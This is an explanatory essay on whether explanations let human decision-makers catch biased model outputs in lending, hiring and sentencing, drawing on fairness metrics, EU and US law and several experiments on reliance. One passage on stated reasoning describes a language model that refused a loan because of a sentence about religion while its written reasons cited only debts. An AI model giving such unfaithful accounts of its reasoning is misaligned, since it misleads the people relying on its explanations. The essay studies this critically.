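# Explanations as a check on biased model outputs in human decisions

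## Biased outputs, explanations and the argument that links them

Banks, employers, courts and hospitals use predictive models to help make decisions about people. Such a model takes data about a person, such as a loan application, and returns a score, a recommendation or, if it is a language model, text. A loan officer, recruiter, judge or doctor sees this output and then makes the decision. Burrows notes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that many workers now apply for jobs through AI screeners. Burrows formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces the law against workplace discrimination.

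The models learn from records of earlier decisions. If those decisions were discriminatory, a model can repeat the discrimination and may amplify it, as Dodge, Liao and colleagues point out in *Explaining Models* (2019). A common safeguard is to show the person making the decision an explanation next to the output, so that they can see a bias and correct for it. The field of explainable AI (XAI) develops such explanations. If someone later complains of harm, an audit of past decisions is the fallback.

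### Bias and unfairness

"Bias" can mean a pattern in a model's outputs or a wrong done to someone. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) uses the word in the first sense, for a systematic shift in decisions caused by some attribute of the input. The paper leaves open whether the shift is also unfair, which depends on the task. A model that turns down applicants with heavy debts is biased in this sense, but few people would object. Many more would object to the same shift against applicants of one religion. This section therefore calls an output biased if it is a score, recommendation or text that systematically favours or disfavours a group, and treats its unfairness as a claim that needs a further argument.

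Suppose a bank's model scores 100 men and 100 women, and recommends approving 60 of the men and 40 of the women. These proportions come from Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, who deliberately trained a biased model on data from real small loans to see how people would handle its advice. Sex is a protected attribute, meaning that the law restricts treating people differently because of it. For US lenders, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) lists race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance and the good-faith use of consumer credit rights.

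The parity ratio is the approval rate of the disadvantaged group divided by that of the advantaged group:

parity ratio = (40/100) ÷ (60/100) ≈ 0.67

A ratio of 1 means equal approval rates. A ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign, but its legal basis is narrower than its popularity suggests. The threshold comes from 1978 hiring guidelines, under which enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact" (EEOC, 2024). The employer can still defend the procedure by showing that it is valid for the job, and a gap based on small numbers may not count. Each participant in the Goyal study saw five men and five women at a time. In a batch of that size, three approvals against two also gives a ratio of 0.67, but the difference is only one person. With 100 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap this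 large about once in 200 times.

Those guidelines cover employment, so applying the 0.8 line to loans takes it outside their scope. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind them. For decades the federal credit regulation also endorsed an "effects test", under which a neutral lending criterion could count as discrimination because of its unequal effect on a group (lawyers call this disparate impact). The CFPB removed that test in April 2026, and neutral criteria now break the rule only if they are proxies designed or applied with the intention of favouring or disfavouring a protected group. The change took effect on 21 July, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), and two organisations sued over it in October, as Rouzer reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over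 Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). While the rule stands, a ratio of 0.67 at a US lender is a reason to look closer but does not in itself establish a violation of federal credit law.

A proxy is an input that is not protected but correlates with a protected attribute. Attendance at a women's college is a proxy for sex, and a zip code can be one for race. Proxies matter in lending because, under the CFPB's rule, age is the only protected attribute a credit score may include. A lawful American loan model would therefore not contain the applicant's sex, but it could still produce the split of 60 and 40 by giving lower scores to graduates of women's colleges. The loan records that Goyal and colleagues used had no column for sex, so they had to invent one.

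The parity ratio takes no account of who would have repaid. For that one needs the error-rate disparity, the difference between two groups in how often the model wrongly judges them. Suppose that 50 of the 100 men and 50 of the 100 women would in fact repay on time, and that the model's recommendations fall out like this:

| | Would repay, model approves | Would repay, model refuses | Would not repay, model approves | Would not repay, model refuses |
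|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 men | 45 | 5 | 15 | 35 |
| 100 women | 35 | 15 | 5 | 45 |

The model refuses 5 of the 50 creditworthy men (10%) and 15 of the 50 creditworthy women (30%), a disparity of 20 percentage points. It also approves a larger share of the men who will not repay than of the women who will not, by the same margin. Because it is right about 80 people in each group, a bank that checked only accuracy would miss both disparities. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2024) measures fairness by gaps of this kind, in a task where a model predicts from a short biography whether someone is a professor or a teacher.

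The two measures can give different results. If 60 of the men and 40 of the women would repay, and the model picked out exactly those people, the error-rate disparity would be zero but the parity ratio would be 0.67. Some would call that model fair because it makes no mistakes, while others would ask why fewer women can repay and whether a bank should pass that disadvantage on. Goyal and colleagues chose the parity ratio partly because laypeople find it easier to understand, and they note that no system can satisfy every definition of fairness at once.

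### Kinds of explanation

One of the refused women works full time, wants a fairly large loan and went to a women's college. Suppose the model gives points for each input, adds them up and recommends approval if the total is above zero.

A feature attribution gives each input a number for how far it pushed the output up or down. For a loan applicant, the numbers might be +0.5 for full-time work, +0.2 for occupation, −0.4 for size of loan and −0.6 for college, for a total of −0.3. Goyal and colleagues showed such numbers in a bar chart, with blue bars for inputs that pointed to repayment on time and red bars for those that pointed to late payment. For text, attributions can be shown by highlighting words. In the biographies that Schoeffer and colleagues used, a word's colour showed which occupation it counted towards, and the intensity showed how much.

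A counterfactual explanation gives a change in the input that would have changed the output. For example, if this applicant had attended a college for which the model neither adds nor subtracts points, her total would have been +0.3 and the model would have recommended approval. Dodge and colleagues built explanations of this type for a model that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. One of their explanations, "Changing this person's race changes the prediction", states bias in a single case about as directly as an explanation can.

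Explanations by similar cases compare the applicant with similar past borrowers and show how those loans turned out. If 11 of the 20 nearest matches paid late, the officer learns that the refusal was borderline. Dodge and colleagues observe that people find such explanations easy to understand, but the explanations may reveal little about how the model works.

Stated reasoning is the written reasons a language model gives for its own output. It is ordinary prose, so people can read it without a chart. Arcuschin and colleagues treat it as one more output to monitor and don't assume that it describes the computation behind the answer. In their example, a model refused one loan application and approved another that differed only by a sentence about religion. Its stated reasons were about the applicant's debts and did not cite religion.

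An explanation can also be local, covering a single output, or global, covering the model as a whole. The loan officer usually sees local explanations, one file at a time, but the ratio of 0.67 describes 200 people as a group.

The source of the numbers in an explanation matters as much as their form. Some models are simple enough to read. Logistic regression, a standard method in credit scoring and elsewhere, multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. Anyone with the list of weights can see what the model does with each input. In the reoffending model of Dodge and colleagues, the weight on being African American was 0.177, and it fell to −0.036 after they adjusted the training data to reduce bias. A weight of zero would mean that race had no effect. A large neural network has no such short list, so its users depend on a post-hoc explanation,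 which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. Two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, estimate feature attributions this way for almost any model.

An explanation produced by a separate method may not match what influenced the model's output. A faithful explanation identifies those influences, whether or not it sounds plausible. An unfaithful one can still sound plausible. For example, "the loan is too large for this applicant" is a sensible reason for a refusal even when the applicant's college decided the outcome.

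### Following and overriding

A person who receives a recommendation can follow it or override it, and the recommendation can be right or wrong. Schoeffer and colleagues name the four combinations:

| | Person follows the model | Person overrides the model |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation correct | Correct adherence | Detrimental override |
| Recommendation wrong | Detrimental adherence | Corrective override |

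The accuracy of the final decisions is the combined share of correct adherence and corrective overrides. All four cells describe reliance, which is a behaviour, rather than trust, which is an attitude. Schoeffer and colleagues warn against inferring one from the other. For example, an officer short of time may follow a model that he or she distrusts.

The loan example shows why the table is needed. If the officer suspects the model of bias against women and approves 15 of the 60 women it refused, women's approvals rise from 40 to 55 and the parity ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.92, well above the warning line. If those 15 are the creditworthy women whom the model wrongly refused, every override is corrective and the decisions are right for 95 of the 100 women. If the officer picks the 15 at random, about 4 overrides are corrective and 11 detrimental, and the decisions are right for only about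 73 women, compared with 80 for the model alone. The parity ratio is 0.92 in both cases. The error-rate disparity also shrinks in the random case, because the new mistakes favour women and offset the old ones. Schoeffer and colleagues therefore distinguish between fairness gains that come from shifting errors between groups and those that come from correcting mistakes.

### The argument for explanations as a safeguard

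Researchers have often expressed, with some confidence, the hope that explanations will help people catch biased outputs. Dodge and colleagues wrote that explanations give people a better interface to the model, "enabling people to identify and address fairness and other issues". Schoeffer and colleagues collect further examples, including a 2020 claim that explainability can be seen as the capacity "to reach and guarantee fairness in ML models". They reply that no reliable evidence shows existing techniques can do this. The hope still appears in the title of a 2026 paper, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, which compares parole judgements that people made unaided, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus a graphic about the system's ethnic bias.

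Spelled out, the case for relying on explanations has five premises.

1. A person decides, not the model. The loan officer uses the model as a guide, weighing its output with other evidence. If the officer approves whatever the model recommends, the model has become an oracle: its output is in effect the decision, and an explanation has nobody to inform.
2. The explanation can show the bias. Something on the officer's screen has to reveal that the model disfavours women, even where the only trace of sex in the file is the name of a college.
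3. A person who sees the bias corrects the right cases. The overrides have to reach the 15 creditworthy women whom the model refused and leave its 45 correct refusals alone.
4. The explanation is true of the model. If the college lowered the score, the attribution has to show the college. An officer who reads that the loan was too large will check the wrong thing.
5. Where these fail, a later audit finds the harm, and the prospect of it makes people careful.

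Premises 1 to 4 must all hold in the same decision for the explanation to work as a check on bias. Each can fail separately, and an experiment can hold one fixed to test another. Schoeffer and colleagues chose logistic regression so that their explanations would be faithful, which let them assume premise 4 and study how people use a faithful explanation. Goyal and colleagues also used logistic regression and took their attributions directly from its weights. Officers who work with a neural network would not have the same assurance that its explanations are faithful.

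Premise 5 is a fallback and makes two claims, one about audits after harm and one about deterrence. An audit after harm examines a system's past decisions following a complaint, a lawsuit or a reported injury. It might establish that the bank wrongly refused 15 women, and lead to compensation for them, without changing what other banks do. Deterrence is a change in behaviour before any harm. It happens only if lenders expect both detection and a sanction, and expect them early enough to change how they choose and supervise their models.

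## Whether the person or the model makes the decision

Whether a person or the model makes a decision depends on how the person uses the model's output, not on their job title. One loan officer may weigh the software's output with other evidence, while a colleague using the same software approves whatever it recommends.

### Telling a guide from an oracle

A high rate of agreement between a person and a model does not show that the model makes the decision. Suppose two loan officers each agree with the model in 95 of 100 files. The first reads the application, forms a view and then looks at the recommendation, which usually matches because the model is good. The second reads only the recommendation. To tell them apart, one would have to change the recommendation and keep the rest of the file the same. The second officer's decisions would flip, and most of the first officer's would not.

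The swing is a rough measure of how far the model determines the officer's decisions. It is the approval rate when the model recommends approval, minus the approval rate for the same files when it recommends refusal. A swing of 100 percentage points means that the officer always follows the model, and a swing of zero means that the officer ignores it. Most real use falls in between. A bank can hardly give its officers false recommendations about real applicants, but experimenters can assign recommendations at random, and several have.

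*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026), a study of Danish recruiters, defines the usual terms for a person's role: a person in the loop takes part in every decision, a person on the loop supervises and steps in when needed, and a person out of the loop does neither. These terms describe a position in a workflow, so a person can be in the loop without contributing to the decision. The second loan officer, for example, is in the loop for all 100 files but adds nothing to any of them.

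It is harder to tell whether the person or the model decides when a judge reads a risk score before sentencing. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, but not to let it determine the sentence. The judge must also name other factors that independently support the sentence. A judge can meet this requirement and still follow the score, by finding independent reasons for the sentence it suggested. The score made the difference if a defendant with the same record and a lower score would have received a different sentence. This may vary from case to case, since a judge might disregard the score when the record is clear and let it decide borderline cases.

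If a model ranks 5,000 job applicants and a recruiter reads only the first 50 files, the recruiter decides about those 50 with the model's help, while the model alone screens out the other 4,950. Explanations do little good here, even if the recruiter studies them closely, because if the model ranks women too low, most of the evidence is in files the recruiter never opens.

### SCHUFA and the European rules

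In the third hard case, one company runs the model and another employs the person who uses its output. SCHUFA is a German agency that sells credit scores to banks. A lender refused a loan to a woman called OQ in the court papers, and she asked SCHUFA what had gone into her score. The agency told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

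That argument mattered because of Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The right does not apply if a law authorises the decision, if the decision is necessary for a contract or if the person has explicitly consented. In the last two cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

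The word "solely" could let an organization avoid the rule by putting an employee between the model and the applicant. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines they revised in 2018. Under the guidelines, the employee's oversight must be meaningful rather than a token gesture, and the employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21). The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, applicants would be left without an explanation, because the agency would not have to explain a decision it had not made and the bank could not explain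 a score it had not calculated. The test is close to the distinction between guide and oracle, since it depends on how the bank uses the score rather than on who signs the letter. The Court did not specify how strongly the bank must draw on the score, and the rate at which the bank's decisions agree with the score is not enough to measure this, for the reason the two loan officers illustrate.

While Article 22 is mainly about whether a person takes part, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much, as something overseers must be able to stay aware of. Article 26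 requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a share of wrong outputs that an overseer must catch.

The European Commission's *AI Act* page classes software that sorts CVs and credit scoring that can deny people a loan as high-risk. The duties for these uses were due to apply in August 2026, but the Parliament and the Council postponed them a few weeks earlier in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026). The European Commission now gives the starting date as 2 December 2027. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards meant to help companies comply were late, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Most were still unfinished in October 2026.

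### How far people follow biased advice

Both laws rely on people sometimes rejecting biased recommendations when they are free to do so. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people do this, using 528 participants in the United States who screened CVs for 16 occupations. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were White, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's assigned group. The researchers signalled race through candidates' names and their membership of student and heritage societies. These four candidates were all qualified, with work histories that an earlier panel had rated about equally good. The fifth was plainly unsuitable and was included to check that participants were paying attention.

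Participants had to pick three people, so they normally chose a majority from one racial group. They received no advice in the first round. In the other three, a simulated AI recommended candidates, showing no racial preference, a moderate one or a severe one. To set the moderate level, the researchers ran the CVs through three real language models and measured how often they favoured White candidates. For some participants, the researchers reversed the direction of the preference. In the severe condition, the AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

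For the eight well-paid occupations, the results were as follows:

| Advice | Recommendations favouring White candidates | Probability that a participant chose mostly White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| No racial preference | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate, for White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe, for White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate, against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
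| Severe, against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

The swing between the two severe conditions is 81 points, and for the low-paid occupations it is 71 points. Under moderate bias, the more realistic level, participants' choices did not differ significantly from the AI's recommendations.

A low opinion of the AI's advice gave participants limited protection against its bias. Those who rated the recommendations as poor still became about 45 points less likely to choose mostly White candidates for well-paid jobs when the AI severely disfavoured them. Among those who called the advice unimportant, choices moved by only 4 points on average when it matched a familiar stereotype, with White candidates in the well-paid jobs and others in the low-paid ones, but by 49 points when the severe bias ran the other way. Perhaps people are less alert to kinds of discrimination they have not heard of. If so,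 that is a problem for oversight, because a model can pick up a bias that matches no stereotype.

The design probably makes the swing larger than it would be in a personnel department. The four candidates were equally good, so participants had little reason to prefer one and lost nothing by following the advice. Using a recommendation to break a tie is reasonable. Most participants were also not professional recruiters, and they had a time limit. However, Wilson and colleagues chose that limit to match the pace of real CV screening, and real shortlists contain many near-ties.

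In a study at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier taken a test of adding numbers or played a game in which they could repay borrowed money or keep it. The professionals' pay depended on how an applicant they had chosen performed, which gave them a reason to think for themselves.

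About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received advice from a "generic" model, which used the applicants' gender and nationality. It favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. The rest received advice from a "fair" model without those two inputs. The researchers told the people with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how each characteristic had counted in an applicant's grade.

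The professionals followed both models at the same low rate. Even when the model graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the model's recommendations. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias.

By the guide-and-oracle test, these professionals made their own decisions, but biased advice still affected them. Without advice, they favoured women over men. Advice from the fair model removed that gap, while advice from the generic model led them to favour men and to discriminate against Italians. The generic model's influence on each choice was weak, but it was in the same direction over thousands of choices, which was enough to reverse the gender gap.

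The professionals also had biases of their own. When asked before the task which kinds of applicant they preferred, Germans tended to prefer Germans, and Italians preferred Italians. These preferences showed up in their choices just as strongly with either model as with none. In interviews afterwards, 13 participants said they saw their role as representing their employer and were not inclined to challenge its guidelines, and they asked for clearer rules about when to override. So premise 1 can hold and the check can still fail, if the person deciding passes on some of the model's bias and adds their own.

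People copied the advice in one experiment and nearly ignored it in the other, but these results need not conflict. Over-reliance and under-reliance are not fixed traits, and the same task can produce elements of both. In a fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people gave the AI's predictions too little weight overall, largely because they were overconfident about their own judgement. They also made less effort when the AI was confident. Differences between the tasks in the first two experiments would contribute to the contrast in results. Wilson's participants chose between near-equals, while the professionals could use visible differences in education, income and interview scores.

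### What agreement and accuracy can miss

An organisation worried about over-reliance might check whether its staff become less accurate when they have the model's advice. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, show why accuracy may not fall even when something important has changed. They used signal detection theory, which separates how well a person can tell two things apart from how much evidence the person wants before saying yes.

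Take an investigator who reviews benefit claims for fraud. Let H be the share of fraudulent claims that the investigator flags (hits) and F the share of honest claims flagged by mistake (false alarms). The function Z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Then

sensitivity: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

criterion: c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

An investigator with a higher d′ is better at telling fraudulent claims from honest ones. One with a higher c demands more evidence before flagging a claim. Suppose one investigator flags 69% of the fraudulent claims and 16% of the honest ones, and a colleague flags 84% and 31%. Both have a d′ of about 1.5, and if half of the claims are fraudulent, both are right about 76% of the time. But c is about +0.25 for the first investigator and −0.25 for the colleague, who flags almost twice as many honest claims.

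Benk and Miller showed 290 people in Britain sets of 16 words and asked whether each set contained a given theme. Some people worked alone. Others received yes-or-no recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, with or without additions such as an explanation. Another group got no recommendation but could explore evidence supplied by the AI.

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but the criterion did. It was 0.19 lower for people who received only a recommendation than for people who worked alone, and 0.34 lower for those who also got an explanation. The group that saw evidence without a recommendation did not differ significantly from the people who worked alone. People who knew more about the subject were better at spotting themes, but their criterion was no more stable than anyone else's.

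Participants without AI were very cautious about declaring a theme present, so a lower threshold might even be an improvement. The result therefore doesn't prove that recommendations make people reckless. The puzzles also involved no protected groups. The result still matters for bias, because if a model flags one group's claims more often and each flag leads the investigator to require less evidence, that group will bear more of the false accusations. A report on staff accuracy might not reveal this.

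The stated source of advice can matter even when the advice stays the same. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. A list beside it showed which of the five answers were correct. The mark was too harsh in one version, where four answers were correct and the work deserved an 8, and too lenient in the other, where only one was correct and it deserved a 2. Half of the teachers read that a colleague had given the mark and half that an AI system had, and then they all gave their own mark.

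The teachers' own marks were on average 1.4 points away from the correct one when the harsh mark came from a colleague, and 1.6 points away when it came from an AI. After adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds, the researchers estimated the difference at 0.3 points, or 22%. For lenient marks, the label made no significant difference. Megalokonomou and her colleagues wanted to test the reassurance "don't worry, a human will check the AI's work," as she is quoted in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*.

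A few tenths of a point is a modest effect, and the teachers under-corrected their colleagues' harsh marks too. The study is relevant because the task was easy. Many teachers left part of the error in place even with the answer key on the screen. On average, these teachers were slightly unwilling to let an AI grade students at all, so general enthusiasm for AI does not explain their deference. The direction of the error is also worrying, because an unduly harsh mark, like the model's refusal of a creditworthy woman, is a wrong judgement that takes something away from the person judged. Goulas and colleagues did not vary the students' sex or ethnicity, so we cannot tell from their experiment whether teachers correct harsh marks less often for some groups than for others.

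### Recruiters who made shortlists fairer

The best evidence in favour of human review comes from a study of real recruiting. Kaya and Bogers analysed 27 months of data, covering 58,765 vacancies, from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Recruiters there search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact about 23 candidates for each vacancy. Since 2023 the system has first offered them a list of 100 recommended candidates. They can work through the list and then search further, or skip it and search by themselves.

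The researchers measured fairness to women by the parity ratio. The ratio would have been 0.70 if Jobindex had simply contacted the AI's top candidates. It was 0.81 for recruiters who skipped the AI's list and 0.85 for those who used the list and then searched.

The comparison between the last two figures is the weaker one because vacancies were not assigned at random. Recruiters chose when to consult the list, partly based on the job's industry and how difficult it seemed, so the jobs in the two groups may differ in ways that affect how many women get contacted.

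A comparison within the same vacancies avoids this problem. For the 37,070 jobs where recruiters did consult the list, the AI's top candidates had a ratio of 0.71. The ratio was 0.79 for the candidates recruiters contacted from the list and 0.88 for those they found afterwards through their own searches. The recruiters improved on the model's selection, and improved more when they searched for candidates themselves. The ratio was also lowest for candidates who only appeared on the recruiter's screen, higher for those whose CV the recruiter opened, and highest for those who got a message.

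The model served as a guide in part because the recruiters were professionals and could search the whole database, so its ranked list did not exclude anyone. Jobindex also hid names, photographs and gender from them. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the model may have learned its bias from earlier years, when recruiters could still see names and photographs. If so, the human check worked partly because Jobindex had removed the information that people had once used to discriminate.

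The ratio compares men and women in the database as a whole, so it cannot separate corrective from detrimental overrides. It is reassuring that vacancies with higher ratios did not get fewer positive replies from candidates. Despite this limitation, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that people simply accept what a model gives them.

### Green's objection and the reply

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 such policies and argues that they can do harm even when everyone obeys them. He argues from empirical evidence that people cannot reliably perform the oversight the policies expect of them. He adds that a promise of human oversight makes a flawed tool look acceptable, so an agency can adopt it without showing that it is good enough for the job. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame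 the front-line employee who was supposed to catch the error.

The experiments give his first claim considerable support, but not enough for a sweeping version of it, since Jobindex's recruiters did reduce a bias. However, those recruiters had time, an independent way to search and a say over the final list, and a rule that only requires a person to be present guarantees none of these. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary of the Joint Research Centre study by the Commission's own staff, also concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

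The usual reply is that people are biased without a model too, so the failure of oversight doesn't justify going back to unaided judgement. There is plenty of evidence that unaided people are biased. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2004 field experiment in which CVs with White-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than similar CVs with Black-sounding names. Unaided recruiters at Jobindex under-selected women, and the Italian and German professionals preferred their compatriots before any model advised them. But the size of human bias varies a lot with the setting. Wilson's participants showed no significant racial preference until a biased model advised them, so their bias came from the model.

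The reply is strong against anyone who wants to ban such models because oversight fails. It does not really answer Green's point that the promise of oversight should not count as a reason to approve a tool unless somebody has shown that the oversight works. The comparison between human and machine bias also tends to hide a difference in scale. A prejudiced loan officer harms the applicants who come to one desk, and they can try another bank, whereas a biased score from an agency like SCHUFA goes to every bank that buys it.

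Green would still let agencies use algorithms, but only after an agency justifies using one at all and produces evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would be able to review and reject the agency's case. The equivalent for a bank would be to test its officers on invented files with deliberately biased recommendations and count how many of the wrong ones they reverse.

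## Whether an explanation can show the bias

Even a loan officer who weighs the model's output carefully can correct only the biases that the screen shows. Explanations often don't show them, because bias is a pattern across many cases and most explanations describe a single case. Suppose a woman is refused a loan, and her chart shows −0.4 for the size of the loan. The chart would look the same at a bank that approves men and women equally often and at a bank with a parity ratio of 0.67. To tell the two banks apart, the officer has to know how the model treated other people. An officer who kept a tally might notice the pattern after a few hundred files, but would have found it without the help of the explanations.

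The severity of this problem depends on how the bias got into the model. We assume for now that every explanation is accurate, though real explanations may not be.

### One loan score, three sources of bias

A common way to explain a linear score, which is a weighted sum of the inputs, is to compare the applicant with the average applicant:

attribution = weight × (applicant's value − average value)

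The attributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score. Goyal and colleagues used a variant of this method in their loan experiment. For loan size, they multiplied the weight by a normalised value, and for categories such as employment status, they showed the weight itself.

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants relative to the average and approves anyone whose total is above zero. A woman who works full time applies for $12,000. The bank is considering three models that all use her job and the size of the loan. One also uses sex, another college, and the third earlier borrowing. Yes-or-no inputs count as 1 or 0.

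| Input | Weight | Her value | Average | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time work (all models) | +1 | 1 | 0.6 | +0.4 |
| Loan in $1,000s (all models) | −0.1 | 12 | 10 | −0.2 |
| Female (sex model) | −0.8 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Women's college (college model) | −1 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| Earlier borrowing in $1,000s (borrowing model) | +0.05 | 10 | 20 | −0.5 |

With the sex model her total is −0.2, and the bank refuses her. A man with the same job and loan gets +0.4 for his sex, which brings his total to +0.6. The officer can see the problem without outside knowledge, because every applicant's chart has a bar for sex.

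With the college model, her total is −0.7. Without the college it would be +0.2, so the chart correctly shows that the college caused the refusal. However, a real form would give the college's name, and the officer will see a bias against women only if they know it is a women's college and think of the connection.

Most charts would not contain even that clue. Among 100 men and 100 women, an average of 0.1 means that 20 people went to a women's college, all of them women. Suppose that without the penalty the bank would approve 60 men and 60 women, including those 20, and that the penalty makes it refuse those 20 but changes no other decision. Approvals for women fall to 40, and the parity ratio falls to 0.67. The other 40 refused women did not go to a women's college, so their charts show +0.1 for college, which counts slightly in their favour.

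The borrowing model is biased in a different way. The bank wants to lend to people who will repay, but it trained this model to predict how much interest a customer will bring in. In the past it lent women smaller sums, so even women who repaid in full brought in less interest. This applicant borrowed and repaid half the average amount and loses 0.5 points for it, which makes her total −0.3. The attribution is accurate, since earlier borrowing does predict interest, and having borrowed little looks like an ordinary reason for caution. No bar on the chart shows the mistake, which is that the model predicts interest instead of repayment.

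### What people saw in the loan experiment

Goyal and colleagues tested the difference between the sex model and the college model in an experiment. They recruited 369 people in the United States, probably few of them lending experts, and analysed the answers of 350 after excluding those who failed more than one attention check. Each person judged ten loan applicants with the biased model's predictions on the screen, before hearing anything about fairness. They then received some information about the model's bias and judged ten more applicants. Some participants saw each applicant's sex, while others saw a college and used a model that disfavoured women's colleges. In each group, some participants saw a bar chart explaining each prediction, and the rest saw only the prediction.

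The information in between, called a disclosure, was about groups. Everyone learned that the model had approved women at about 65% of the rate for men, and that this failed the 80% rule. Some of the participants who saw colleges also got a chart showing how strongly each college was associated with women or men. The others got only a general warning that models can discriminate through proxies, such as zip codes for race.

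Explanations helped people recognise the bias when the profiles showed sex. Participants who saw the charts rated the model's fairness 0.89 points lower on a five-point scale than those who didn't, and the share who gave unfairness as a reason for disagreeing with the model rose by 33 percentage points. When the profiles showed colleges, the charts made no significant difference to either measure.

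The effects on people's decisions were less encouraging:

| Change in the parity ratio of people's decisions | Sex shown | College shown |
|---|---|---|
| From explanations, before any disclosure | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| From disclosing the gap, without explanations | +0.09 (not significant) | +0.04 (not significant) |
| From disclosing the gap, with explanations | +0.09 (not significant) | +0.10 |
| From disclosing the gap and the colleges' link to sex, with explanations | – | +0.16 |
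| From explanations and the fullest disclosure together, compared with neither | +0.01 (not significant) | +0.03 (not significant) |

Explanations lowered parity in both groups, including the one that noticed the bias, because participants accepted fewer women. With charts, the share of women they accepted was 13 percentage points lower when they saw applicants' sex and 7 points lower when they saw colleges, while their acceptance of men did not change significantly. Their written comments suggest one reason. Without charts, people judged colleges by reputation or said they had never heard of them. With charts, some wrote that applicants from women's colleges had not gone to a good college, which is how the model had scored them.

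Disclosure combined with explanations improved parity for the proxy by 0.16 when participants also learned which colleges were associated with women. Most of that gain offset the loss of parity the explanations had caused. Participants given both disclosure and explanations were not significantly fairer than those given neither.

Two features of the design complicate this result. The researchers assigned the applicants' sex so that women in the data repaid on time less often than men. Following the bias therefore made people slightly more accurate by the experiment's own standard, and accepting fewer women was not always a mistake. Every participant also received some kind of disclosure, so the second round had no comparison group without one. Practice, or the hint that the researchers cared about fairness, could account for part of the improvement. But participants without explanations had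 the same practice and hint, and their parity did not improve significantly.

People have trouble recognizing a proxy if they don't know what it stands for. One participant who received the general warning thought Bryn Mawr was a women's college but did not know how to identify discrimination from the charts. Even after the full disclosure, some people struggled to remember which colleges were which.

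Readers with more knowledge and more time may do better. *The doctor's blind spot*, a newsletter article, describes a 2026 study in which Courtney Lyles and colleagues asked clinicians, epidemiologists, behavioural scientists, engineers and data scientists to examine explanations of a medical imaging model together. The panel found patterns that looked medically meaningful but came from biases in the data. The article does not report how many it missed. The setting was also very different from a loan officer's, because a panel like this can study the model's general behaviour before anyone uses it, and someone on it is likely to recognise a variable that tracks race or poverty.

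### Why leaving out sex does not make a model fair

A bar for sex in an explanation can reveal bias, but the absence of one does not show that the model is fair. Under the idea researchers call fairness through unawareness, a model is fair if it does not use the protected attribute. The college model meets this definition and still produces a parity ratio of 0.67.

Removing the proxies as well is difficult. *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) describes a parole model that has no data on ethnic origin but may still use the number of previous offences, which can reflect past racial bias in policing. Since most data reflect some past bias, developers may have to choose between removing nearly everything and keeping inputs they know to be biased.

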